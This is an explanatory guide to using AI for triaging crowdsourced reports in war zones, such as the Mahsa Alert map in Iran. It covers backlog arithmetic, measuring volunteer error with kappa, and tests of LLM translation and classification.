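# Using AI to triage unverified crowdsourced reports in conflict zones: risks and safeguards

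## How reports from a war zone reach a public map

Crisis mapping means collecting accounts of an emergency from the people living through it and plotting them on a map that others can use. In a war, these accounts concern air strikes, checkpoints, troop movements and working hospitals, and they come as text messages, photos and videos. People send some directly to a mapping team, and the team finds others on social media. Volunteers, often far from the fighting, translate the accounts, work out where they come from, check whether they are true and publish those that pass. Teams often receive more than they can check, so artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate for reducing the number they have to review.

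Here, a report is one message, photo or video about an event. The contributor is the person who sent or filmed it, and the verifier is the volunteer or staff member who checks it. The backlog is all the reports that nobody has yet verified, rejected or closed.

The method developed in Kenya, where violence followed the December 2007 election and the government banned live media coverage. In *Ushahidi, or 'testimony'*, Okolloh describes asking readers of a personal blog for eyewitness accounts and soon being "overwhelmed by the volume". Within days, volunteer developers had built a website, Ushahidi, to map the accounts. Its staff approved every report by hand and phoned or emailed senders where they could. They posted credible reports they could not confirm with a note saying so. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, an international group of volunteers used the same software to map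 messages about trapped people and shortages of food and water. The volunteers sorted the reports manually, and verifying and triaging so many was the hardest part of the work, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti*.

### Mahsa Alert

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire began on 8 April (Iran Human Rights, 2026). Iran had no public warning system for missiles. *Offline by decree* (Index on Censorship, 2026) found that the authorities sent mass text messages to threaten people who connected to the foreign internet, but never to announce an air raid.

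Mahsa Alert, a website and phone app, tries to fill that gap. Holistic Resilience, a nonprofit that helps Iranians get around internet censorship, runs and funds it. During the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, the nonprofit's director was working with other organisations to keep Iranians connected to the international internet so they could get information such as strike alerts and evacuation maps, according to Marketplace's *Iranians are left without internet access amid Middle East conflict* (2025). Accounts differ on where the team is based. AppleInsider's *There's an app for that*, which relays WIRED's March 2026 reporting, places the activists in Iran. Raznet's *Attack Without a Hack* includes the project's own technical account, which describes diaspora Iranians building for users inside the country. This account is safer to rely on because it is first-hand.

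The map shows confirmed attacks, evacuation warnings from the Israeli military, suspected checkpoints, medical facilities and thousands of surveillance cameras. According to AppleInsider, daily users went from almost none to more than 100,000 within days of the war's start, and about 335,000 people had used the app in 2026 by late March. Only about 28 percent of them were in Iran, or some 94,000 people, roughly one Iranian in a thousand. The true share could be higher, depending on how the team counted, because tools for evading censorship can make a phone in Tehran appear to be abroad.

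### One report, step by step

Suppose a resident of Tehran films smoke rising over a nearby street. The video first has to leave the country, but during the war Iran had less than 1 percent of its normal internet connectivity. One way to send it was through Starlink, the satellite internet service, whose use Iran's parliament criminalised in 2025. Ahmad Ahmadian, executive director of Holistic Resilience, estimated for Michigan Public (2026) that the country had about 50,000 receivers. A contributor without access to a receiver may hold the video for hours or days before anyone outside Iran sees it.

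In the next step, intake, Mahsa Alert's volunteers receive messages on Telegram and collect photos and videos from social media. A careful team saves a copy at this point because platforms delete violent footage. The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates conflicts from open sources, runs every item through an automatic archiver that stores the media, a screenshot and a hash (a string of characters computed from the file). If anyone later edits the file, its hash will no longer match the stored one.

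Someone then has to read the report. Mission 4636 was a text-message service that handled Haitians' calls for help. Its volunteers spent more effort on translation than on any other task, with categorising second, according to the project report on Jungle Light Speed. Iranians abroad who read Persian can skip most of the translation work that a foreign team would have to do.

Geolocation means using what a photo or video shows to work out where it was taken. Researchers compare its buildings, signs and skylines with satellite images and other footage. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, had accounts of one strike in Tehran that named several places. Its researchers used the footage to narrow these to two exact points: a base of the Basij state militia and a residential building nearby.

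Verification begins only at this stage. A verifier uses evidence beyond the report itself to establish what happened, where and when. Much of this work relies on corroboration, which is support from a source that does not share the report's origin. The Globe Post (2026) reported that Iran Human Rights required documentation and at least two independent, direct sources when counting the people killed in the January 2026 protests, and that the work was still going on weeks later. Independence is the difficult requirement. In July 2026 the Institute of Mass Information (2026), a Ukrainian media monitor, found at least 26 Telegram channels carrying nearly the same list of streets that Russia was supposedly about to strike. The list came from a single anonymous channel, so together they amounted to only one source.

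A checked report gets a label showing how reliable it is. Airwars graded the Tehran case a "likely strike" because its sources agreed that a strike had taken place but did not establish whether American or Israeli forces carried it out. Mahsa Alert has a separate map layer for confirmed attacks, which the team and outside investigators have checked against footage.

Reports can be published as map entries, which people have to look up, or as alerts, which are warnings pushed to people's phones to prompt them to act. An entry on the commercial map Liveuamap from 1 September, *U.S. air force striking Iranian targets around the strait of Hormuz* (2026), consists of that headline, attributed to US officials, with a province, a time and a link to the post it came from. Mahsa Alert publishes both map entries and alerts. Its updates average about 100 kilobytes, small enough for a brief or poor connection,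 and the map then works offline, so a family that has fled to an unfamiliar town can still find a hospital or avoid a checkpoint. Some warnings reach people by word of mouth. Ahmadian told Fox Business' *With no missile alerts and a regime's internet blackout, app offers lifeline* that users check the surroundings of relatives' homes and tell them which places to avoid, which may explain part of the app's large audience abroad.

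### Where the queue forms

In a small team, the same people may do all of this. Volunteers built the Libya Crisis Map in 2011 at the request of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, and had enough people to divide the work. UN Volunteers' *Online volunteers help UN response to Libyan humanitarian crisis* describes the teams. A media monitoring team found and edited items from news and social media, and a geolocation team added coordinates. A report creation team did basic quality control, approved the reports and passed the "critical" ones to a verification team. An analysis team turned the results into charts and trends for the UN. More than 150 volunteers started the work, OCHA recruited another 150 within 72 hours, and the map ran for three months.

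The verification team saw only the critical reports. Intake takes seconds and a geolocated video may take hours, so unverified reports pile up. Mahsa Alert had more than 3,000 waiting in late March. In early April its volunteers were analysing about 100 tips a day, and some colleagues were working close to 16 hours a day, according to Fox Business. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken about a month even if no new reports had arrived, and the war lasted 40 days. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures are about a week apart and analysing a tip does not always settle it. The scale of the war also suggests a heavy workload. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* reports that Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group with its own network inside the country, documented 6,324 separate incidents between 28 February and 8 April, or about 158 a day. The group does not present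 its count as complete.

Clearing the queue would still not let Mahsa Alert warn people before a strike. VOI's *Mahsa Alert An Iranian-Made App to Monitor Air Strikes* notes that the app relies on manual verification and is not fully real-time, but the greater limit is that people can only report a strike once it has happened. Volunteers in Israel and Ukraine have built faster alert apps that rely on warnings instead. Israel's RedAlert relays official warnings from the Home Front Command before or during the siren, according to its App Store listing, and the App Store's *eAlert* page describes a Ukrainian app that notifies users when an air raid is declared in their area. Mahsa Alert is better suited to dangers that last or have been announced, such as a checkpoint, a military site next to a block of flats, or an Israeli evacuation notice that residents cannot load because the internet is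 down. Processing these reports hours sooner does help.

### What war changes

Much of the early experience with crisis maps came from natural disasters and applies poorly to war zones. When volunteers began mapping Libya, iRevolutions' *Crisis Mapping Libya* contrasted the "permissive environment" of Haiti with Libya's hostile and still unfolding situation. The volunteers mapped more than 220 reports in the first 48 hours, but they password-protected the map at OCHA's request.

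Warring parties have a stake in what a public map shows, and Holistic Resilience says that the Iranian government has both hacked it and sent it false tips. Contributors also run risks that few earthquake survivors face. Amnesty International's *Tortured, disappeared, executed* reports that Iranian authorities criminalised online activity as espionage, which is punishable by death. Such fear also reduces the number of reports. Okolloh found that people in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo worried about reprisals, and that many were on the run with no time to write and sometimes no way to charge a phone. The Congo map received far fewer reports than its makers expected, although the conflict was severe. An area with no reports on a war map may therefore be safe, or people there may be unable or afraid to report.

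Shutdowns and closed roads remove the usual ways to check reports. Iran's internet shutdown lasted 88 days, until the authorities restored a restricted service on 26 May. Reporters inside the country told CPJ, the Committee to Protect Journalists, that when information came by telephone they often had no photograph, video or document to check it against, and access to the struck areas stayed heavily restricted even after the strikes eased. Shutdowns also remove correction by the crowd, which Ushahidi's founders counted on. In Kenya in 2008, someone posted a false report of violence in the town of Garissa, and within hours several other people had written in to say that the town was quiet. Such corrections depend on people being online and unafraid to send them.

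### Triage, verification and two kinds of error

Triage means deciding which reports people look at first, which they group together and which they set aside. It does not establish that a report is true. A planted report, meaning a false one sent to mislead, can describe a missile launcher beside a school in convincing detail. A system that puts this report at the top of the queue has sorted it correctly, but the verifier still has to find out that the launcher does not exist.

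Precision and recall measure how well a triage system flags reports. Precision is the share of flagged reports that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of all the reports the system should flag that it does flag. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 reports arrive in one day, and the system has to flag those that describe a danger people could still avoid.

| | Describes an avoidable danger | Does not | Total |
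|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 150, or 53 percent, and recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Even at 53 percent precision, the system would help verifiers a great deal. If they can open 100 reports a day, they will find about 10 that describe an avoidable danger by taking reports as they come, and about 53 by working from the flagged pile. However, nobody may ever open the 20 reports of avoidable danger that the system missed.

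Two other kinds of error affect the public. A false alert warns of a danger that does not exist, and a missed event is a real danger that someone reported but the team did not pass on in time. The table does not directly show how many of either occur. Each of the 70 wrongly flagged reports takes a verifier some minutes to check, and becomes a false alert only if the verifier also wrongly accepts it or if there is no verifier. Each of the 20 overlooked reports becomes a missed event if the danger was real and no one else's report of it got through.

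### What an AI could be allowed to do

The idea of handing part of this work to software is almost as old as Ushahidi. Its early companion project, SwiftRiver, aimed "to use algorithms to make humans more efficient at sifting through data", according to a developer quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. The magazine identified four clues such a tool could use: where a report came from, the sender's reputation, how it compared with other reports, and whether its timing made sense. Current AI models can also analyze a report's text and images, so a team now has more to decide about how much to delegate. It could let a model do any of five things.

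- To sort: the model assigns each report a category, such as air strike, checkpoint, medical need or spam. A mistake puts the report in the wrong pile, where a person may still come across it.
- To group: the model joins reports that seem to concern one event, so that a verifier opens forty videos of an explosion as one case. If it merges strikes on two neighbouring streets, one of them disappears from view.
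- To rank: the model sets the order in which people read. With 3,000 reports waiting and 100 read each day, a place near the bottom amounts to rejection, though nobody has decided to reject anything.
- To judge credibility: the model estimates how likely a report is to be true. This is already a part of verification, and a verifier who sees a low score may look less hard.
- To publish: the model puts an entry on the map or sends an alert without a person's approval. Its mistakes then go directly to people who may leave a shelter or choose a road because of them.

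Software tends to combine these powers. SwiftRiver, for instance, planned to weigh a sender's reputation, so what looked like sorting would also have involved judging credibility. A team offered a "priority score" needs to know whether it reflects only how serious the event would be if it were real, or also the model's estimate of the sender's reliability.

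## Measuring the backlog and the human error rate first

Before a team adds an AI system, it needs to know how many reports arrive each day, how long each takes to check, and how often two volunteers would sort the same report differently. These numbers are harder to see than the size of the backlog, but without them the team cannot tell whether the system would shorten the queue, or whether its mistakes would be worse than those the volunteers already make.

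### What shortens a queue

A hypothetical team that receives 140 reports a day and can check 100 adds 40 a day to its backlog. After 75 days, the backlog reaches 3,000, roughly the size of Mahsa Alert's in late March. If the volunteers check reports in order of arrival, a new one then waits 30 days.

Many reports concern the same events, so suppose the team installs software that groups duplicates, and this cuts arrivals by 30 percent, to 98 a day. The backlog stops growing. However, the team now gains on it by only two reports a day, and needs 1,500 days, or more than four years, to clear it. When arrivals and capacity are this close, small changes matter a great deal:

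| Change | Arrivals per day | Checked per day | Backlog of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 100 | Grows by 40 a day |
| Grouping removes 30% | 98 | 100 | Gone in 1,500 days |
| Grouping removes only 28% | about 101 | 100 | Grows slowly |
| Grouping removes 30%, but checking the groups takes 3% of volunteers' time | 98 | 97 | Grows by 1 a day |
| Grouping removes 30%, and a new volunteer checks 20 a day | 98 | 120 | Gone in about 136 days |

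If a team guesses how many reports arrive or what share are duplicates, it could easily be wrong by more than the two-point difference between the second and third rows.

Daily averages also hide bursts. CrowdFlower, a company that splits large jobs into small online tasks, handled text messages for Mission 4636 in Haiti. At the peak, its workers and volunteers filtered more than 5,000 messages in an hour (Hester, Shaw and Biewald, 2010, *Scalable crisis relief*). If one night of air strikes brought in 300 extra reports, the invented team would need 150 days to clear them at two a day.

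Counting reports can also mislead because some take far longer than others. Suppose the team has 1,800 minutes of volunteer time a day. Four reports in five take 5 minutes, and the fifth is a video that takes 70 minutes to geolocate. The average is 18 minutes, which gives the capacity of 100 a day, and the 140 arrivals need 2,520 minutes. If all 42 duplicates that the software removes are quick ones, removing them saves only 210 minutes and leaves 2,310 minutes of work. The backlog still grows, even though arrivals have fallen by 30 percent. The team therefore needs to know how much time its duplicates take, as well as how many there are.

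### Old reports and reports nobody can verify

Much of a 3,000-report backlog may no longer be worth checking. A month-old message about a checkpoint is of little use to someone choosing a road today. An expiry rule closes such reports after a set time, which should depend on the kind of event. A team might close checkpoint reports after 24 hours and evacuation notices when their deadlines pass, but keep strike reports open for months because people may still need to know about a damaged hospital or unexploded munitions. If 2,400 of the 3,000 reports have expired, the team could clear the remaining 600 in about 27 days with grouping and the extra volunteer.

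Expiry means that some true reports will never be checked. That happens anyway when 140 reports arrive and volunteers can check only 100, but an expiry rule lets the team count the reports that go unchecked. A team should record how many reports expire each week, by kind and area, because a shrinking backlog might only mean that more warnings are expiring unread.

Nobody has found an expired report to be false, so it needs a different label from a rejected one. It is also worth keeping, because a new report may make it useful again. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Haiti map's team plotted reports it had tagged "not verified" and could then see whether different sources described similar things in the same area.

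Measuring the backlog can also help morale. CrowdFlower's volunteers could see how many messages were waiting. Hester and colleagues heard from some who felt hopeless when the number was high and from others who found it motivating, and suggested letting people hide the count.

Other reports are recent and important, but no amount of work will verify them. An anonymous text may describe soldiers in a neighbourhood without internet, include no photo, and leave no way to question the sender. Vague locations cause the same difficulty. In a doctoral thesis, Dillingham (2013) had three people classify how each of the 3,606 reports on the Haiti map described its location. Going by the majority's classification of each report, 72 percent gave only the name of a feature, such as a town, and very few gave a distance or direction from a feature. If the name covers a whole district, a verifier with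 no other clue cannot narrow it to a street. The map nevertheless gave exact coordinates for each report, which may have made the locations look more precise than they were.

A sensible team limits the time it spends on each report it struggles to verify, perhaps to 30 minutes, then closes it as "could not verify" and reopens it if new evidence arrives. It should count these reports too. If a quarter of all reports end this way, faster software may help the team close them sooner, but the team will not verify more than three quarters of reports without new evidence.

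### How accurately volunteers sorted reports in Haiti

The most detailed figures on volunteers' accuracy come from the 2010 Haiti earthquake. They cover the Mission 4636 text-message service and the Ushahidi map. Students at Tufts University, near Boston, ran the map, which used some of the service's messages.

Camponovo (2013), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Volunteered Geographic Information for Emergency Response*, recategorised the messages on the map and compared the results with the volunteers' categories. Volunteers could give each message up to 8 main categories and 42 subcategories. The two sets were consistent for 49.88 percent of messages at the level of main categories and 26.59 percent at the level of subcategories, so about 50 percent of messages seemed to be in the wrong main category and about 73 percent in the wrong subcategory. An earlier independent review had estimated an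 error rate of 36 percent.

Camponovo's figures measure disagreement with one person, who could be wrong too. They also depend on what counts as a match. Suppose a message asks for food, water and a tent. A volunteer ticks food and water, and the second reader ticks all three. These answers differ under a strict rule but agree on the main need under a looser one. The figure is lower for subcategories, which is unsurprising because they give two people many more ways to differ.

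The independent review was probably *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* by Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011). It evaluated the whole project, including how widely relief organisations used the map and whether it met real needs, and covered only the first two weeks, 12 to 26 January. Its 36 percent figure may therefore be based on different messages and a different definition of a correct answer. *Haiti*, a 2013 iRevolutions blog post that defends the map against its critics, still describes the evaluation's findings as "mixed". The two error rates do not give a reliable range for another team, but both are high enough that no team should assume its volunteers' labels are correct.

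The text-message operation had a different problem: most messages never got a useful category. According to the summary by Hester and colleagues, volunteers and workers left the category blank for 44 percent of 22,269 messages and chose "Other" for 41 percent. Only 3,160 messages, or 14 percent, received a specific category such as "Emergency" or "Vital logistics". An AI model trained on these labels would mostly learn to leave the category blank or choose "Other".

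Usually only one person reviewed each message, so Hester and colleagues concluded that they could not calculate accuracy by comparing workers' answers. But some messages reached several people, because senders repeated them or because the platform briefly reissued old ones when the queue was empty. Mission 4636's records contain 1,971 such messages. Workers agreed on 94 percent of emergencies, excluding two troublesome categories, "Other" and "Response".

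This looks far better than Camponovo's result, but it concerns the category on which workers agreed most. It also compares people who followed the same instructions, and people who misread an instruction in the same way will agree with each other and all be wrong. For example, volunteers were supposed to use the "Response" category for aid that was already arriving, but the instructions were unclear and they commonly used it for requests for food.

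The results for locations were better. Kreyòl-speaking volunteers and the students in Boston placed messages about equally accurately, and accuracy rose significantly when the students refined points that the Kreyòl speakers had already placed. The Kreyòl speakers were much faster, with a median time from a message's arrival to its location on a map of under 5 minutes, including translation, compared with more than 4 hours for students working without them. A team should therefore record who handled each report, or it may credit new software with an improvement that came from recruiting people who know the area.

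Errors on the Haiti map are harder to trace. Its records had separate fields for approval and verification, and a report that the Karibe Hotel had collapsed, for example, was approved but not verified. But as Dillingham points out, the records did not show how volunteers had changed a report. Nobody could later tell whether a wrong category came from the sender's wording, the translation or the person who filled in the form. Saving each change, with the time and the role of the person who made it, would avoid this.

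### Few figures from wars and elections

The Haiti results are weak evidence about war. Volunteers put only 52 of the 22,269 messages (about one in 430) under "Threats", so the results provide almost no information about how well people sort reports of armed danger.

Comparable error rates for conflict and election maps, including those in Libya, Syria and Kenya, are hard to find. The Standby Task Force's *Libya Crisis Map Deployment Report* reviews the 2011 map that the volunteer network worked on for the UN. The review relied mainly on feedback from volunteers and officials, and the network warned that it was neither independent nor exhaustive. UN staff who worked most closely with the map valued it, while others at the UN thought nobody had yet shown what live maps were useful for. These opinions help in deciding whether to run a map, but they do not show how many of its reports were wrong.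 In Kenya in 2008, reports were approved ad hoc, which would have made errors difficult to measure afterwards.

### Taking a baseline

A team can produce its own figures in a few days. It starts with a random sample of, say, 200 reports from everything it received in the past month, including those it rejected, never opened or let expire. If it samples only published reports, it won't find the dangers it missed. The month should include both quiet and busy days.

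Random sampling works poorly for rare kinds of report. A category as rare as "Threats" in Haiti would appear less than once, on average, in a sample of 200. The team can draw extra reports of the kinds it cares about most, but it should analyse them separately because including them would distort the overall figures.

Next, the team writes down what each category means and tries the instructions on about 20 other reports to catch problem categories like "Response". Dillingham gave each of the three readers a table of 12 classes with an example of each, and put the location descriptions in random order. Readers could choose "uncertain" and explain why. Each person needed about four hours for all 3,606 descriptions, or about four seconds per description. Sorting a whole report takes longer, but the total can still be modest. If two people each spend three minutes on every one of 200 reports,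 they need 20 hours in total, in which the invented team could have done about 67 checks.

The two people then code the sample blind, meaning that neither sees the other's answers or what the team originally decided. Erle, Crowley and colleagues, who worked on a volunteer mapping project with the US emergency agency FEMA, describe agreement between coders as a common way to judge accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the question is whether a report, if true, describes a danger people could still avoid:

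| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 145 | 155 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The coders agree on 175 of 200 reports, or 87.5 percent. That sounds good, but most reports are an easy "no", and two people answering at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. The first coder answers "yes" 22.5 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so by chance both would say "yes" to 4.5 percent of reports (0.225 × 0.20). Both would say "no" to 62 percent (0.775 × 0.80). Chance agreement is therefore 66.5 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

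κ = (0.875 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the second coder had answered "no" for every report, the two coders would still have agreed on 77.5 percent of reports, but kappa would have been 0.

With three or more coders, a team can use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. Dillingham's readers scored 0.418 overall. They scored 0.776 on descriptions that gave coordinates and only 0.169 on the "uncertain" class, so they often disagreed even about which descriptions were unclear. On a widely used scale, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial", though Dillingham notes that such labels are arbitrary. A team should also check agreement directly on the reports that matter most. In the example, at least one coder saw an avoidable danger in 55 reports, but both saw it in only 30 of them.

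To settle the 25 disagreements, the coders discuss each one or ask a third person to decide, and the team keeps their original answers. Suppose 12 of the 25 turn out to describe an avoidable danger, 9 marked only by the first coder and 3 only by the second. Adding the 30 they agreed on gives 42 cases. The first coder found 39 of them, a recall of 93 percent, and the second found 33, or 79 percent. Precision was 87 percent for the first coder and about 83 percent for the second. The team can later score an AI system against the same settled answers. With only 42 cases, though, the second coder's true recall could plausibly lie between about 66 and 91 percent, so a small difference between a person and a machine could be due to chance.

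Both coders may also have missed the same danger. To check, a third person can reread 30 of the 145 reports that both marked "no". If one of the 30 describes an avoidable danger, the coders probably missed about five in all, although an estimate from a single case is very rough.

The measurements so far cover sorting. The team needs a smaller, slower test to learn how often it is wrong about whether a report is true. A verifier who has not seen the cases repeats the verification of perhaps 30 published or rejected reports, working from the original material. If each report takes an hour, the test takes 30 hours. The results will be imprecise, but even three or four reversed decisions would be a reason to fix the checking before speeding it up.

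Throughout these steps, the team should record how long each report waited and how long someone spent working on it. If a report waits nine hours for ten minutes of work, a tool that cuts the work to five minutes will save little time. Moving the report up the queue or adding a volunteer to the night shift might save much more.

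## Sorting, grouping and ranking reports by machine

A team with a baseline can test software against its own volunteers, one task at a time. A clumsy translation delays a verifier by a few minutes if the original is beside it, but a ranking error can leave a warning unread. It makes sense to automate the tasks where mistakes do the least harm first, starting with translation, then categories, place names and the grouping of duplicates, and finally ranking.

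### Translation

Translation was the biggest task for Mission 4636's volunteers, so software could save a lot of time. A team can use a dedicated translation system or a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text and follows written instructions.

Machine translation tends to work better in the direction a mapping team needs most, from the contributor's language into the team's own. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested LLMs on 16 varieties of Arabic, including Palestinian, Syrian, Sudanese and Yemeni. Most models turned dialect into good English. When translating from English, many wrote formal Arabic even when the instructions named a dialect. *Alexandria* (2026), a dataset covering 13 dialects, showed the same gap, and North African dialects were the hardest. A team can therefore rely on a model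 more for reading messages than for answering them. Jon and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test sentences in training, so they may do worse on real messages.

Most of the remaining mistakes are dangerous because they change the meaning. According to *LQM* (2026), errors of meaning accounted for 68 to 92 percent of the total error weight when LLMs translated Arabic dialects into English. If a model mistranslates a local word for a checkpoint, the English sentence may still be fluent, and a verifier who reads no Arabic has no reason to doubt it.

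*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared how well freely available models handled Persian and Burmese when translating texts about COVID-19. It used spBLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. By the paper's rule of thumb, a score below 20 means substantial loss of information, and one above 40 is good enough for following a situation.

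| Into English from | NLLB-200 (translation system) | Aya-101 (multilingual LLM) | Llama 3.2 1B (small general LLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 57 | 36 | 24 |
| Dari | 6 | 34 | 19 |
| Burmese | 58 | 30 | 1 |
| Standard Arabic | 46 | 36 | 21 |

NLLB-200 scored 57 on Persian but only 6 on Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan. It also scored only 14 on Latin American Spanish, which is surprising for such a common language, so the test setup may explain some of the low scores. Still, a team should not assume that a model that handles Persian will handle Dari. The test texts were also much tidier than a frightened person's text message.

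These models are fairly old, and newer ones probably do better. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on seven kinds of Burmese language task. Newer models and those tuned on Southeast Asian languages did substantially better, and size alone mattered less. None of the tasks involved reports from a war.

A team can run a more relevant test in an afternoon. A speaker of the language compares 100 old messages with their machine translations and marks each one where the translation changes the place, the time, the people involved or the danger, ignoring differences in style. Even if the results are good, the team should keep the original message attached to every report, because later steps will otherwise repeat the translation's mistakes.

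### Category

The older way to sort messages is to train a classifier. People label a set of messages, and the program learns how strongly each word or pair of words indicates each label. It then uses what it has learned to label new messages.

AIDR, a free platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, used tweets labelled by volunteers to train a classifier. After an earthquake in Pakistan in September 2013, volunteers from the Standby Task Force spent roughly six hours labelling about 1,000 tweets as informative or not, and found about 200 informative. Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014) reported in *AIDR* that the classifier then reached an AUC of up to 80 percent, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen informative tweet above a randomly chosen uninformative one up to about 80 percent of the time. This helps a team decide which tweets to read first, but it does not show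 how many informative tweets they would miss if they stopped reading halfway down the list. Classifiers also lose much of their accuracy when reused in another disaster, even a similar one, so each crisis needed new labels. Nickson (2013) reported in *Using Twitter for good* that volunteers using AIDR still had to deal with a lot of noise, and that nobody had measured how much.

In 2013, three data science fellows built a similar tool for Ushahidi's users, a prototype that suggested a report's language, category and location and flagged near-duplicates. They had data from 27 earlier uses of the platform, ranging from elections in India to burglaries in Atlanta. One of them told Mitchum (2013) that the first version was "not very good yet". iRevolutions' *Automatically Classifying Crowdsourced Election Data* (2013) describes a separate trial of a classifier trained on election reports from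 the public. iRevolutions reported that it was 91 percent accurate in classifying whether a report concerned violence. As with agreement between coders, though, high accuracy may mean little if most reports are clearly not about violence.

The company Dataminr later gave Ushahidi three new models, for category, location and language. Ushahidi's executive director told Dataminr (2024) that work which had taken a hundred volunteers a couple of days now took a couple of hours. Dataminr published no accuracy figures alongside this claim, so it is hard to weigh the time saved against any mistakes the models make. The company also built a classifier for Insecurity Insight, a group that records attacks on health care in conflicts. According to Dataminr, the classifier picks out possible incidents in English, Arabic and French, which staff then verify. This is a sensible division of work, but it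 does not catch incidents that the classifier misses.

An LLM can start sorting reports without labelled examples. The team writes a definition of each category and gives the model a fixed form to fill in for every report. The form might ask for the type of event, the place as the sender wrote it, the time of the event and whether the danger continues. Each field should allow "not stated", and the model should copy out the words that support its answer so that a verifier can check the answer quickly. Ordinary software can reject any answer that does not fit the form.

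*AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM, Mistral-NeMo, with a keyword search on 500 tweets from the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. The LLM received either short instructions or longer ones that described each category.

| | Keyword search | LLM, short instructions | LLM, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | 100% precision, 2% recall | 52%, 99% | 46%, 100% |
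| Shelter requests or offers | 100%, 20% | 73%, 40% | 75%, 38% |
| General requests for help | 49%, 24% | 55%, 48% | 69%, 23% |

The LLM found nearly every report of a missing person, with about one false hit for each true one, but it missed more than half of the general requests for help. When the instructions described the categories, a larger share of its flags for these requests were correct, but it found only 23 percent of the requests. More careful instructions can therefore make a system worse for a team whose priority is to miss as few reports as possible.

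Newer models do much better on average. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models and settings in April 2026. Two experienced coders sorted 150 invented interviews with refugees by the main need in each, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. Each model coded every interview seven times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Thirty-two of the 46 scored at least 0.80, a common threshold for reliable coding, and the best matched the human answer 93 percent of the time.

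These averages hide a weakness in a category that matters in a war, physical safety, which covers violence, conflict and theft. Of the 14 reliable models the researchers examined closely, 13 made a disproportionate number of mistakes in this category. People often describe such threats indirectly. When the models were wrong, they usually chose a real but secondary need, so a message about hunger in a street full of gunmen could end up under "food". All 14 also had some trouble with needs outside the listed categories and tended to force them into the nearest one.

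Marston and colleagues recommend that people review everything in the weak categories, such as physical safety, and only spot-check the strong ones, such as food. Reviewing the physical safety messages will not catch threats that a model has filed under food, so a team should also sample the food messages for missed danger. It could also add a separate yes-or-no question about armed danger to the form, so that one message can count as both food and danger, although the study did not test this.

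Settings also affect accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 when it answered directly and 0.84 when it reasoned first, so a team that picks the cheapest setting may get more mistakes. One of the better models, GPT-oss-120b, can run on a team's own server, which avoids sending reports to an outside company. The results may overstate the models' performance because the interviews were in English, an AI model wrote them, and KoboToolbox, which ran the study, builds this kind of tool.

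Tests on real posts from a war give lower figures. *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (Nemkova, Ubani and Albert, 2025) tested whether models could tell if 1,000 Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine mentioned human rights violations. With instructions alone, GPT-4 had 78 percent precision and 92 percent recall. With examples added, precision rose to 86 percent and recall fell to 79 percent. The task was also hard for people, and two trained annotators disagreed on 184 posts. Only 34 posts were in Ukrainian and the rest were in Russian, so the test shows little about how well the models work in Ukrainian.

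A later study, *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025), changed the language of the instructions but not of the posts. Three of the stronger models missed roughly 28 to 35 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 5 to 8 percent of other posts. Their results changed little with the language of the instructions, while those of two small open models varied widely. Some instructions were in Burmese, but no posts were, so the study does not show how well the models would sort reports from Myanmar.

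Choosing a category can also involve a political judgement. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had models classify 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon as battles, protests, violence against civilians and so on. Four small off-the-shelf LLMs classified 62 to 79 percent of events correctly. Two models the researchers trained on 81,104 African conflict records reached 94 to 97 percent, though the test events came from the same database, so their style was familiar to these models. One of the small LLMs labelled up to 18 percent of battles as violence against civilians. Adding loaded phrases to a description changed the small LLMs' labels in up to two thirds of cases in Cameroon, but hardly affected the two models trained on conflict records.

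A team can check whether the names of armed groups affect how the system categorises reports by swapping those names in 50 reports and counting how many change category. Few should change if the events described are otherwise the same.

### Place names

A report such as "they hit the street behind the bakery in Karimabad" names a place but doesn't give the coordinates needed to map it. Software usually finds them in two steps. It picks out the words that name a place, then looks them up in a gazetteer, a list of place names with their coordinates. This saves a volunteer from searching for each name by hand. It is much easier than geolocating footage, but it proves much less because it only locates the place the sender named.

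Mitchum's example of an accident at "State & Lake" shows how the first step can fail. A person from Chicago knows that these are two streets, but a program may label them as a government and a body of water. The second step fails when several towns share a name, or when senders spell a name in different ways. A program may also pick the wrong place from a message that mentions several. If someone writes that they are in Shiraz and that a strike hit their cousin's street in Isfahan, the program should map the report to Isfahan.

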